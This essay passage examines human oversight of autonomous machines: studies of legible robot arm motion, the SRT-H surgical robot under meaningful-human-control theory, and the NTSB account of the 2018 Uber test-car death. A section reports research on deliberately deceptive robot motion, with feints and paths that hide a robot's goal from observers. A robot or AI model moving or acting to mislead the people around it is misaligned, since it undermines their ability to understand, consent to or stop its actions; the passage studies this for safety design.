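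The main measure was coordination time, which ran from the robot's first movement until the participant named the cup or reached for the right ingredients. It was 33 per cent shorter with legible movement than with predictable movement, and shorter for 17 of the 18 people. It was much longer with functional movement. When the cups stood far apart, legible movement had no advantage over predictable movement, because the direct path was clear enough.

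The 33 per cent difference did not carry over to total task time. Fifteen people finished the whole task faster with legible movement than with predictable movement, but the average difference was not statistically significant. In the videos, some participants who had picked the right cup early hesitated and looked back at the robot to check. Checking seems sensible with an unfamiliar machine, and people may do it less with practice, but a single session can't show that.

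Twelve of the 18 preferred the legible movement. They also tended to rate it as more predictable than the movement designed to be predictable, and a few described the direct path as inefficient. The researchers suspected that people were rationalising, and mistook the movement that was easier to work with for the one they would have expected. To check, the researchers asked 16 people online, who had no task to coordinate, which of two videos better matched their expectation. About 70 per cent of the choices were for the direct path. Designers should therefore be careful about asking users whether a robot "moves as expected", since a yes may only mean that the robot was easy to work with.

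Participants felt no safer with legible movement than with predictable movement, and the functional movement did not frighten them much. Most were willing to work while the arm was twisting next to them. The researchers thought this might be because people trust a robot too much in a laboratory. If so, feeling safe is poor evidence that someone understands what the robot is doing.

### Knowing in time

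Legibility matters ethically because it lets people respond to what another person or a robot is doing. They can agree to the action, fit their own actions around it, or stop it only if they know what it is while there is still time.

How early people can read a robot's intention affects whether they can stop it in time. Suppose a robot arm needs three seconds to reach a pan of hot oil, and the cook needs one second to hit the stop button. If she can tell after one second that the arm is going for the pan, she has a second to spare. If she can tell only after two and a half seconds, she can't stop it in time. Formally, she is on the loop in both cases, with the same power of veto. (Supervisors of automated cars can also notice a problem too late.) An engineer who chooses the shape of the arm's path therefore also decides, within limits, whether she can use her veto in time.

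The tea experiment directly supports the claim about fitting one's actions around the robot's, but it supports the claim about stopping the robot only indirectly. People who recognise a goal sooner should be able to object to it sooner, but neither the video experiment nor the tea experiment tested whether they do.

A person can understand what a robot is about to do without agreeing to it. If a care robot brings a spoon towards a man's mouth and he stays still, his stillness can count as consent only if he could see that the spoon was coming to him and was able to turn away or refuse. A man who can't move his head has not agreed to anything by keeping still, however clear the movement was.

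Legible movement also has drawbacks. A curved path takes longer or requires the arm to move faster, and it uses more of the table. When the planner also has to avoid obstacles, the legible path can run closer to one of them than people expect, because going to that side reveals the goal. A person who lives alone and asked for that cup gains nothing from the detour. Dragan and colleagues suggest that predictable movement is best when people are close to the robot but don't need to coordinate with it, and that functional movement may be enough when people need neither to be close to the robot nor to coordinate with it.

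### People who delegated nothing

The user who said "Bring me the tea" knows the goal, so the direct, predictable reach mainly helps her. Her visitor may not have heard the request, and the legible reach helps anyone in the room who has to work out the goal from the robot's movement.

Bystanders arguably have a stronger claim to this help than the user does. The user chose to have the robot, gets the tea, and can usually switch the arm off. The visitor didn't choose any of this and may be unable to switch the arm off, so moving out of the way may be her only form of control. It seems fair for the user to wait an extra second for her tea if that gives the visitor time to move her hand.

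Bystanders have only a limited claim to information, though. The visitor needs to know where the arm is about to be, but not what the user's tablets are for. A robot that announced every errand to the whole room would protect bystanders but compromise the user's privacy. Movement has an advantage because it can show which drawer the arm is going to without revealing why.

Many people who share a space with robots are neither users nor passers-by. A warehouse worker may spend a whole shift walking among mobile robots that get their errands from a scheduling system. *But where are you going*, a paper on such robots, observes that most studies of robot motion took place in laboratories or public spaces, and that different factors may matter most in industry. The worker has more practice than a visitor at reading the machines, but she also meets them far more often and can't leave without losing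 pay. She has not delegated anything to the robots just because her employer decided to bring them in.

### What a clear movement leaves hidden

One objection is that people need to know much more than a robot's goal. Suppose the robot swings its arm clearly towards a cup of paintbrush water because its software has classified the water as tea. The visitor can see which cup the robot is reaching for but not why, so they can't tell from the movement that the software is wrong. The robot's estimate of how full the cup is may also be wrong, and it could then spill the water even though its movement made the goal clear.

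The objection is correct, but it shows only that legible movement is not enough on its own. Legible movement does help people catch a wrong goal. To stop the robot from serving paint water, the user needs to see which cup it is reaching for, and she can work out for herself why it should be stopped. Errors about weight, grip or temperature need other safeguards.

A bold movement can also mislead people about the robot's level of confidence. The planner exaggerates in the same way whether the software puts the probability that the cup contains tea at 99 per cent or 55 per cent, so an observer could reasonably take a bold swing to the right as a sign that the robot has identified the cup correctly. Engineers could make the arm pause or ask when its confidence is low, so that people know.

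### The same mathematics, used to deceive

A planner that can raise the probability an observer assigns to the robot's true goal can also lower it. In *Deceptive robot motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) kept the same model of the observer but had the planner minimise that probability. When the robot reaches for one of two bottles, its arm first swings towards the wrong one and turns to the right one late. They also produced paths that kept the two goals equally likely for as long as possible, and paths that switched between them. They tested all three strategies with a disc on a screen, and swinging towards the wrong goal deceived people most.

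In one of their seven studies, 12 people played a game against a robot arm in which they had to snatch whichever bottle it was about to take. The arm moved directly in two practice rounds and deceptively in the third. Afterwards, participants rated it higher as an opponent and trusted it less. Seven thought the deception was intentional. Of the other five, two attributed it to a programmer and three to the mechanics of the arm ("it had to stretch its arm out"). Conversely, some participants in the tea experiment said that the functional movement was a trick, although it came from a planner that did not take observers into account. People evidently find it hard to tell deliberate deception from awkward movement.

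Deception isn't always wrong. Opponents in a game expect feints, and one player's trust in the robot did not drop, he argued, because it had broken no rules. The paper also mentions tricking patients into pushing harder during physiotherapy. That is harder to defend, because a patient has not agreed to be tricked unless the therapist warned her beforehand that it might happen.

Dragan and colleagues point out that a robot that always feints becomes predictable, since its opponent soon learns to go for the other bottle. In their simple model of a repeated game, the robot does best by feinting half the time at random, so the opponent can learn nothing from its movements. Similarly, if a robot in a home or hospital occasionally misled bystanders, its honest movements would be less useful to them.

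The objection shows that people need robots to move truthfully but can't tell by watching whether they do. Someone has to inspect what the engineers told the planner to maximise. The deception work notes that it can help somewhat, because a robot that can calculate how misleading a path is can also avoid misleading people by accident. A planner could reject any path that made the wrong goal look more likely for longer than a moment. This check would probably have rejected the functional movement in the tea experiment.

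### Who is watching, and from where

A third difficulty is that a movement's legibility depends on where the observer is. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, point out that legibility planners had assumed an observer who sees everything the robot does. A real person sees the robot from one position. If she faces it across a table, she sees the arm swing to one side. If she sits at the end of the table, the same swing may look like the arm moving slightly nearer or further away. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore make the planner account for the observer's viewpoint. This helps that observer, but someone sitting elsewhere may find the new path harder to read.

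People also bring different expectations, as the five answers about HERB showed. In the tea experiment, the more extroverted participants were less likely to prefer the legible movement, though it sped them up just as much as the others. A blind person can't see the curve, and a small child may see it without concluding anything from it. In some scenes, the robot's intention is hard for anyone to read. If three cups stand in a row and the robot is fetching the middle one, the straight path is already the most legible, because swinging to either side would suggest a neighbouring cup.

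This is a good reason not to treat a high legibility score as proof that people understand a robot's intention. It doesn't excuse designers from trying to make that intention clear. They can test the robot with the people who will be near it, and add a spoken word or a light for those who don't understand the movement.

### Robots with learned policies

The planners in these experiments compute a path from a formula, so engineers can build legibility into the formula. Learned policies have no such formula to adjust. Recent attempts to make them legible use diffusion policies, which refine random numbers step by step into a movement like those in the training data. If the training data contains both straight and curved reaches, the policy may produce either.

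Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, generated many curved paths, ranked them by legibility, and trained a network to draw a path for any requested rank from −1 (most ambiguous) to 1 (most legible). A second network turned the path into movements of a robot arm. In simulation, the arm always reached the right block, and its legibility rose smoothly with the requested rank. At rank 1, it did about as well as Legibility Diffuser, a 2024 system built only to maximize legibility. Shi and colleagues suggest that ambiguity might be useful against adversaries. Whoever chooses the rank therefore decides whether the robot's movement reveals its intention to bystanders or hides it from them.

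In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the inefficiency of exaggerated movement. They left a trained policy unchanged and added small networks that steer it towards either legible or direct movement. The arm exaggerates only if a geometric test finds another object where it could cause confusion. The table gives their results for reaching towards one of two blocks in simulation. Separation measures how far the path stays from the wrong block, especially early on, and efficiency is higher for shorter paths. On both scales, 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest values in the training data.

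| Policy | Separation, ambiguous scene | Efficiency, ambiguous scene | Efficiency, clear scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion policy | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Legibility Diffuser (their reconstruction) | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Legible only when needed | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.80 |

The selective policy achieves less separation but avoids most of the waste. All three policies reached the right block more than 98 per cent of the time, and the selective one also ran on a physical arm. So engineers can make a learned policy produce the same kind of curve as the earlier planners did, at least when it is reaching for one of two objects.

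Neither team tested these curves on people, so it is still unknown whether people find them legible. Separation is not an especially good proxy for what an observer believes, because it keeps rising as the curve gets wider. The people who watched the disc in 2013 stopped benefiting at a certain point and began to wonder whether it was going to either goal. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues' policy is unlikely to exaggerate more than its demonstrations did, which limits the risk of confusing observers but also limits how legible its movements can become.

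Both systems also receive the goal and the alternatives as inputs. A policy that turns camera images and an instruction such as "tidy the table" directly into joint movements may contain no list of objects from which engineers could identify its next goal, in which case they would not know which goal its movement should convey. They could train the robot to name the next object aloud before reaching for it, but they would have to check that it then reaches for that object.

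## A surgical robot that carries out steps under a surgeon's supervision

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science Robotics* in July 2025, describes a surgical robot that did part of a gallbladder removal on pig organs with nobody steering it. The robot outputs its next step in words before it moves. It is a da Vinci, whose instruments normally move only when a surgeon moves the handles.

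SRT-H (Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer) is run by two learned policies. According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the high-level policy produces a task instruction, a corrective instruction such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag that determines which one to use. The low-level policy turns the chosen instruction into movement. If the clip applier is about to close on two tubes, the high-level policy can switch to a corrective instruction that directs the applier to only one.

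According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary from the online school DeepLearning.AI, the high-level policy issues new instructions every three seconds, based on the last five images from the endoscope (the camera that surgeons pass into the body). The low-level policy plans about two seconds of movement at a time.

### What the robot learned from

To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon has to close and cut two tubes: the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery, which carries blood. SRT-H does only this part of the operation. It grasps the neck of the gallbladder, puts three clips on the left tube and cuts it, then clips and cuts the right tube in the same way. It returns to a resting position after each clip or cut, which brings the total to 17 tasks.

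*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, which contains about 13,188 ordinary demonstrations and 5,155 recoveries on 34 pig gallbladders. In a recovery, the demonstrator deliberately started from a bad position, such as a missed grasp, and corrected it. A surgical resident trained two research assistants without clinical roles to give the demonstrations, and one of them worked on 31 of the 34 organs. To get hundreds of repetitions from each organ, they used clips that didn't lock and stopped the scissors before they closed. They made the real cut only in the last repetition.

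People also prepared the organs by clearing away tissue until both tubes were plainly visible, which is itself a delicate part of the operation. They left out about 10 per cent of the organs because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that branched or crossed the duct.

### Eight successes out of eight

Kim and colleagues then ran SRT-H on eight gallbladders it had not seen before, and it completed all 17 tasks on each. People still loaded new clips and swapped the clip applier for the scissors, as a nurse would, while the robot paused, but nobody corrected its movements. ZME Science, a popular science site that called the test "a full operation" in its headline, reported that the robot corrected itself about six times per procedure.

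Those corrections matter because small risks add up over a long sequence. If each of 17 tasks succeeded 99 per cent of the time and no error could be corrected, the whole sequence would succeed only 84 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 17). The team compared SRT-H with four simpler versions: one without corrective instructions, one without cameras on the instruments, one that skipped a later round of training for the high-level policy, and one that used a single policy instead of two. Kim and colleagues conclude that the two-layer design made the robot better at recovering from bad positions.

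In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, the robot moved more smoothly and moved less, but took about 41 per cent longer. Both used instruments altered to mimic clipping and cutting without doing either, so the comparison can't show whose clips would have held.

Eight successes are encouraging, but a robot that failed on one organ in five would still succeed on eight in a row about 17 per cent of the time. The organs on the bench also didn't bleed or move with breathing. A later paper, *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), reports runs of the same policy in a learned simulator, where the failures included missing the duct with the scissors and grabbing and cutting the wrong tube. Some simulated failures may come from flaws in the simulator, but a supervisor would want to watch for both of these mistakes.

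Another team has since tested a learned policy on live rabbits. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026), the policy completed an appendix removal in three of four animals, using an instrument that cuts and seals tissue with an electric current. In the fourth, a safety program stopped one arm at the handover, before the policy had done anything. In the completed runs, the policy was in control for 34, 17 and 15 seconds and applied the current for 3 to 5 seconds. That gives a supervisor little time to notice an error, and four rabbits on a single day are weak evidence of how often errors occur.

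### The same robot at three levels

Hospitals use robots with much less autonomy than this. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) found 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared from 2015 to 2023, and ranked their autonomy on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Level | What the robot does | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 (86%) |
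| 2 | Carries out preprogrammed actions for a particular task | 4 (8%) |
| 3 | Generates a plan for the particular patient | 3 (6%) |
| 4 and 5 | Works with high or full autonomy | 0 |

The three robots at level 3 mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. A more recent review, *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, puts most commercial systems at level 0. Lee and colleagues' scale starts at level 1, so a da Vinci that only follows the surgeon's hands is at level 1 there and at level 0 on scales that start lower. The level 0 ratings therefore don't show that robots have become less autonomous since 2023.

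The disagreement about the autonomy of bone-milling robots is harder to explain away. These robots prepare a bone for an artificial joint. Software helps plan the cut from a scan, and the robot's arm then mills the bone while the surgeon watches. *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2019) puts one such robot, ROBODOC, at level 2 because it carries out a task that people have selected. Lee and colleagues put another, TSolution One, at level 3 because its software designs the procedure around the patient's anatomy. Since 2015, the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" to stress that none of the robots it has cleared has any autonomy.

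The robot's level affects what the surgeon has to do. If the robot only carries out her plan, her main duty during the milling is to watch and stop it if something goes wrong. If the software made the plan, she also has to judge whether the plan is good, and she needs the time and training to do so. A hospital that thought of the robot as level 2 may have trained her to watch the cutter and never to question the plan, so she might not notice a problem if the arm followed a bad plan exactly. The FDA's description makes her entirely responsible for safety in either case, so the patient has a clear person to complain to, even if the surgeon was never trained to judge the plan.

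SRT-H is also hard to assign to one level of autonomy. People decide that it should clip and cut, as at level 2, but its high-level policy selects each step and correction, which is closer to level 3. A hospital would do better to list which decisions people make and which the robot makes than to argue about its level.

### Tracking: would the robot have stopped?

A list of who decides what doesn't show whether the surgeon has enough control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to define what counts as enough. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, but they intend their account to cover other machines too.

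According to the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, people are responsible for an action only if the process that led to it can respond to reasons and is their own. Someone acting under a powerful drug fails the first requirement, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from this theory and apply both requirements to processes that include machines.

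Their tracking condition requires the whole system, people and machines together, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The system must not only get the right result in the actual case but also be one that would have acted differently if the facts had differed in a way that mattered. They illustrate this with software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well, but somebody noticed that it was relying on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

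A surgeon clipping a gallbladder has a reason to close the two tubes that serve it and to cut nothing else. On a normal, well-prepared organ, SRT-H does what this reason requires. But suppose the tube on the left is really the common bile duct, which drains the liver and must not be cut. A surgeon who recognised it would stop. SRT-H works from instructions about a "left tube" and a "right tube", and its trainers chose organs with two separable tubes. Nothing in the eight trials shows that it would stop. It may be identifying the tubes by their position, in which case it might well clip whatever tube it found on the left.

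The operation can still be under meaningful human control, because the condition applies to the surgeon and the robot together. If the surgeon has exposed and identified both tubes before she starts the robot, her knowledge makes up for what the robot lacks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that a car that can't deal safely with cyclists can still meet the condition if road planners give it a lane without cyclists. Preparing the organ and excluding unusual anatomy likewise keeps SRT-H away from situations it may not handle safely.

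Tracking is then most likely to fail over things that change after the handover, such as a clip that slips or an artery that starts to bleed. The team did run the robot on tissue stained with red dye to look like blood, and it carried on successfully. That is good if the blood is old and harmless. If it comes from a fresh tear, a surgeon may have a reason to stop, and a robot that carries on regardless is not responding to it. In that case everything depends on whether she notices and intervenes in time. The eight trials can't tell us, because nobody had to intervene. (Long runs of faultless clipping would also make it harder for her to keep paying attention.)

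### Tracing: who understands it and knows they will answer for it?

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this condition can go unmet even when everyone means well. In their example, a weapon's programmers know its limits but consider its use the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so each group meets only half of the condition.

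The same could easily happen with SRT-H. Its engineers know that they excluded a tenth of the organs, but they may reasonably think that deciding which patients to treat is a job for surgeons. The surgeon accepts responsibility for her patient, as surgeons generally do, but she has heard only that the robot succeeded eight times out of eight. If it then mishandles a branching artery, the only people who could have predicted the error are engineers who didn't expect to answer for it. This gap is easy to close. Somebody has to tell the surgeon about the excluded organs and train her to recognise them, and she has to be free to refuse to use the robot on them.

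It also helps that the high-level policy gives its instructions in words, because the surgeon can read "clip the left tube" and object before the clip closes. Kim and colleagues' design lets a person give corrections in spoken language too. But on test data, the policy named the right next step 97 per cent of the time and picked the right correction out of 18 only 70 per cent of the time. It evidently doesn't need to be right every time, since it gives a new instruction three seconds later. Still, a surgeon who takes each correction as a reliable account of what is wrong would be misled fairly often. And because a separate policy makes the movement, the instrument can go to the wrong place even when the instruction is right.

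### Can engineers build to these conditions?

An engineer might object that none of this tells her what to build. The tracking condition requires a system to respond "sufficiently" to the "relevant" reasons, and she can't write code for either word. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede much of this, saying that designers will need to set a reasonable threshold for how reliably a system must respond. They also leave open whose reasons count, which could be the surgeon's, the hospital's or the legislator's. People can therefore accept the condition and still disagree about whether a given robot meets it.

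One reply is that the condition is vague where it should be. Courts have long worked with "reasonable care", which is just as vague until somebody says what it requires of a surgeon or a lorry driver. No formula could settle in advance whether a surgical robot should stop for a small bleed. Surgeons have to decide that, so an engineer applying the condition has to ask them.

A more practical reply is that people can test whether the robot would have acted differently. Engineers can give SRT-H an organ with a crossed artery and see whether it stops. They can also turn some of a surgeon's reasons for caution into numerical limits that a program can enforce. In the rabbit experiment, the instruments had to pivot around the point where they entered the body, presumably to avoid straining the tissue there. The system would abort if an instrument strayed more than 5 millimetres from that point,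 and the largest error that day was 0.84 millimetres. Tracing can be tested too, by asking the surgeon before her first case which organs the robot never trained on.

These replies only cover reasons that somebody has thought of. A robot can pass every test on the list, whatever the threshold, and still fail because of something the list omits. The conditions are therefore more useful for finding gaps in control than for certifying that there are none.

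### Control that varies with the task and the tissue

Ficuciello and colleagues work out what meaningful control requires at each level of robot autonomy, starting at level 0. They also argue that the level alone is not enough to determine these requirements, because supervising one robot can be much harder than supervising another at the same level.

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon must be able to do | What makes this harder |
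|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reproduces her movements, scaled down and without tremor | Steer throughout | Little, since the design keeps her in control |
| 1 | Restrains or corrects her movements, for example by resisting when she nears a forbidden region | Override the correction | A robot that works out the forbidden regions itself, by learning |
| 2 | Carries out a task she has chosen | Watch without touching, and stop it | Soft tissue, which shifts with breathing and blood flow |
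| 3 | Proposes a plan | Understand it, compare it with others and approve it in time | Learned plans that nobody can easily explain |

The level 2 examples are ROBODOC and STAR, a research robot that stitched together the intestine of a live, anaesthetised pig and did better than expert surgeons on several measures. ROBODOC cuts bone, which stays where it is, so engineers can measure it beforehand and predict what the cutter will meet. Intestine moves and changes shape while STAR is sewing. A surgeon supervising STAR therefore has to check more often and use more judgement than one supervising ROBODOC, including about whether the robot has adapted well to an unpredicted change.

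By this reasoning SRT-H would need close supervision, since it works on soft tissue and learned its behaviour from examples. Ficuciello and colleagues also want surgeons to be trained to resist the tendency to trust the machine over their own judgement. If something goes wrong, an investigator can check whether the surgeon fulfilled her duties for that robot and tissue. If she neglected them, she may be to blame if more care would have prevented the harm. If she fulfilled them, the investigator should look at other people, such as the maker.

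The proposal is sensible, but Hansen and colleagues justify their work partly by a forecast that the United States will be short of about 20,000 general surgeons by 2030. If a qualified surgeon must watch all of a procedure that takes 41 per cent longer than doing it herself, the robot makes that shortage worse. It would help only if it became much faster, if she could safely watch less closely, or if she could supervise several robots at once. The last two would reduce the control that surgery on soft tissue requires.

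### Losing practice

Supervision also depends on the surgeon being able to take over. Suppose a surgeon removes 100 gallbladders a year, and her hospital buys a robot that can do every case except those with abnormal anatomy. If abnormal anatomy is as common in people as it was in the pigs in the data, the robot will do about 90 of the operations and she will do the other 10. Those 10 are the hardest, and she will have only a tenth of her former practice. Her trainees will be worse off, because they used to learn on the 90 easier cases.

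This argument is a prediction, and there is little direct evidence for it yet. Of the cleared robots, 86 per cent are at the lowest level, so most surgeons who use a robot still make every movement themselves. Ficuciello and colleagues mention the loss of skill only briefly, as one of the themes in discussions of technologically distant robots. It deserves more attention because their own scheme relies on the surgeon's skill to override the robot, and the power to override does little for a patient if the surgeon hasn't clipped an artery by hand for two years.

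Hospitals could reserve some ordinary cases for surgeons to do by hand, or have them practise on simulators. Patients in the reserved cases lose nothing while the surgeon is as good as the robot. Once the robot is clearly better, they accept a slightly worse operation so that later patients have a surgeon competent to supervise the robot. Teaching hospitals already ask something similar of patients whenever a trainee operates. Reserving cases is defensible for the same reason, provided that, as with trainees, the patient knows and an expert is in the room.

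### What the patient agrees to

A patient who signs a form for "robot-assisted surgery" probably pictures a surgeon at the controls, and with most robots he would be right. If software will choose the movements for part of the operation, he ought to know, because he may trust the surgeon but have no opinion about the software. Ficuciello and colleagues suggest telling patients that the surgeon can override the robot and how its results compare with those of ordinary surgery. A surgeon who can't answer a question about the robot's behavior can bring in the engineer.

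Surgeons may find it difficult to tell patients how a robot's results compare with those of surgery by hand. For bone milling, they can give some evidence. In a study of 78 hip replacements that Ficuciello and colleagues cite, no thigh bones fractured during surgery in the robot-milled group, and the implants fitted better on X-rays than in the group that surgeons rasped by hand. But Lee and colleagues found clinical test data for only 19 of the 49 cleared robots. They also found three robots whose makers advertised machine learning that the FDA's summaries didn't mention, so even a conscientious surgeon may have trouble finding out what she is supposed to disclose. An honest account for the first patient treated by something like SRT-H would be that it had worked on eight pig organs outside the body and that nobody knew its failure rate in people.

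Consent to an operation shouldn't count as consent to having a robot perform parts of it. A patient may want his gallbladder removed but want a person to do the cutting, and as long as surgeons can still do it well by hand, there is no good reason to refuse him. If he does agree to the robot, his consent doesn't replace the surgeon's control. He can accept a risk that people have explained to him, but he will be unconscious during the operation, so someone else has to notice any bleeding.

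### When keeping control may harm the patient

Human control and the patient's interests, which have mostly agreed so far, can conflict in microsurgery, where surgeons join blood vessels and nerves at the limit of what a human hand can do. Few people have the skill, and many patients go untreated. A robot that could join small vessels by itself might let less expert surgeons offer these operations. But Ficuciello and colleagues point out that perhaps only the experts could supervise it properly. A rule that every supervisor must be able to do the robot's job would keep the robot from the patients who need it most.

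Training might partly resolve this. Judging a result is often easier than producing it, so a surgeon who couldn't sew a one-millimetre vessel may still be able to see that it leaks or that no blood is getting through. But she couldn't finish the job if the robot stopped halfway. Supervision by a less expert surgeon therefore seems acceptable where the patient can safely wait for an expert, and much less so where a half-joined vessel means losing a hand.

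Emergencies are harder because supervision takes time. Ficuciello and colleagues give the example of severe bleeding from an aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery, where a robot might one day stabilise the patient faster than a surgeon could. One option is for the robot to begin by default while the surgeon has a brief chance to veto. The veto may be of little use if the decisive action is as short as the three seconds of current in two of the rabbits. The other option is to let the robot choose and carry out a limited task without approval. Ficuciello and colleagues call this restricted unconditional autonomy, which no robot had when they wrote, and place it between levels 3 and 4.

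Ficuciello and colleagues describe this as giving up meaningful human control for the patient's good. It might not be, according to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who argue that people can control an outcome without being close to it in space or time. Surgeons might decide in advance, on good evidence, that the robot may seal this kind of bleed. If they know when it fails and accept that they will answer for it, and if the robot reliably tells this kind of bleed from others, both conditions could hold even though nobody can stop the robot during those few seconds.

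The second description seems better, because it directs attention to the decision made beforehand, which people can still examine and change. But a hospital could also use it as an excuse, calling every robot controlled because a committee had once approved it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the parallel argument for weapons, that commanders are in control as long as they follow the official targeting procedure. Somebody has to understand what the machine will do, and a committee's approval doesn't show that anyone does. The patient would also have to consent beforehand. Doctors could ask a man whose aneurysm they are already monitoring whether he would want the robot to act without waiting for a surgeon, but they couldn't ask someone who arrives unconscious.

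## The 2018 Uber test-car death and the limits of human supervision

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), was driving itself along a wide, lit road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The car hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, at 39 miles per hour as she pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk, and she died at the scene. Unlike the gallbladder robot in its eight trials, the car needed its supervisor to step in.

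*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the crash from the car's data and cameras. The NTSB investigates transport accidents to find their causes and does not assign fault or legal liability.

### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which ATG had added cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). It was travelling at 44 miles per hour, just under the speed limit, when its radar first detected Herzberg. The table shows how the software classified her and where it expected her to go.

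| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
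| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software tracked Herzberg the whole time but did not correctly predict her path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was, even though she was walking steadily across the road. When it kept a classification long enough to build up a history of positions, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

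The software planned to steer around Herzberg 1.5 seconds before impact. It registered an emergency only at 1.2 seconds, when steering around her was no longer possible. ATG had programmed the car to delay braking for one second in an emergency, so that the software could check that the hazard was real or the driver could take over, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The car did not alert the driver when this second began. When it ended, the car could no longer avoid Herzberg within ATG's braking limits. ATG had programmed it to sound an alert and slow gradually in that situation, rather than brake as hard as it could to soften the impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

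To save her, the software needed to predict her path earlier. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that the lost second mattered less. The car was about 22 metres away when that second began. Braking immediately at ATG's maximum of 7 metres per second squared would have cut the speed at impact to about 17 miles per hour. But ATG also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and within that limit the car would still have hit her at between 30 and 35 miles per hour. ATG later simulated the crash with revised software, which recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

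### What the driver was doing

A camera facing into the car recorded Vasquez. While the car was moving on public roads that evening, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and braked 0.7 seconds after.

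Her video streaming account played a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet that drivers used to report events to ATG. The tablet's records show that she wasn't using it. The camera couldn't see the phone, so the NTSB inferred what she was looking at from her gaze and the streaming records, but the inference is strong.

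The safety driver told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to ABC15, a Phoenix television station. Nothing blocked the view, and investigators found the street lighting sufficient, though Herzberg may well have seemed to appear suddenly to someone who had just looked up. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, about 74 metres from Herzberg. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

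### Safeguards that ATG had removed or lacked

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could detect pedestrians. ATG switched them off whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its emergency braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Those simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, also repeated the scenario on a closed track with a dummy. The standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

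Until the autumn of 2017, ATG put two people in each car. One watched the road while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. ATG then gave the driver a simpler tablet for the notes and removed the second person, which let it run more cars. The driver now had a reason to look away from the road, and no colleague who could have noticed the hazard or the driver's phone.

ATG rarely watched the recordings from its inward-facing cameras unless somebody had reported a violation. It still identified 18 drivers who had broken its ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained nine. It had no safety division and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. Arizona did not require ATG to submit a safety plan before testing.

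Some of these safeguards were easy to restore. When ATG resumed testing nine months after the crash, Volvo's emergency braking stayed on while ATG's system drove. ATG had changed the frequency of its own radar and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking commands would take priority.

### What happened to the driver and the company

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carries at least a year in prison. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). Under her plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation.

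Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter on undisclosed terms about two weeks after her death, according to *Uber fecha acordo com família de mulher morta por seu carro autônomo*, a report in the Brazilian newspaper Gazeta. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Streetsblog USA, which campaigns for safer streets, commented that Uber was unlikely to be held accountable for its safety lapses.

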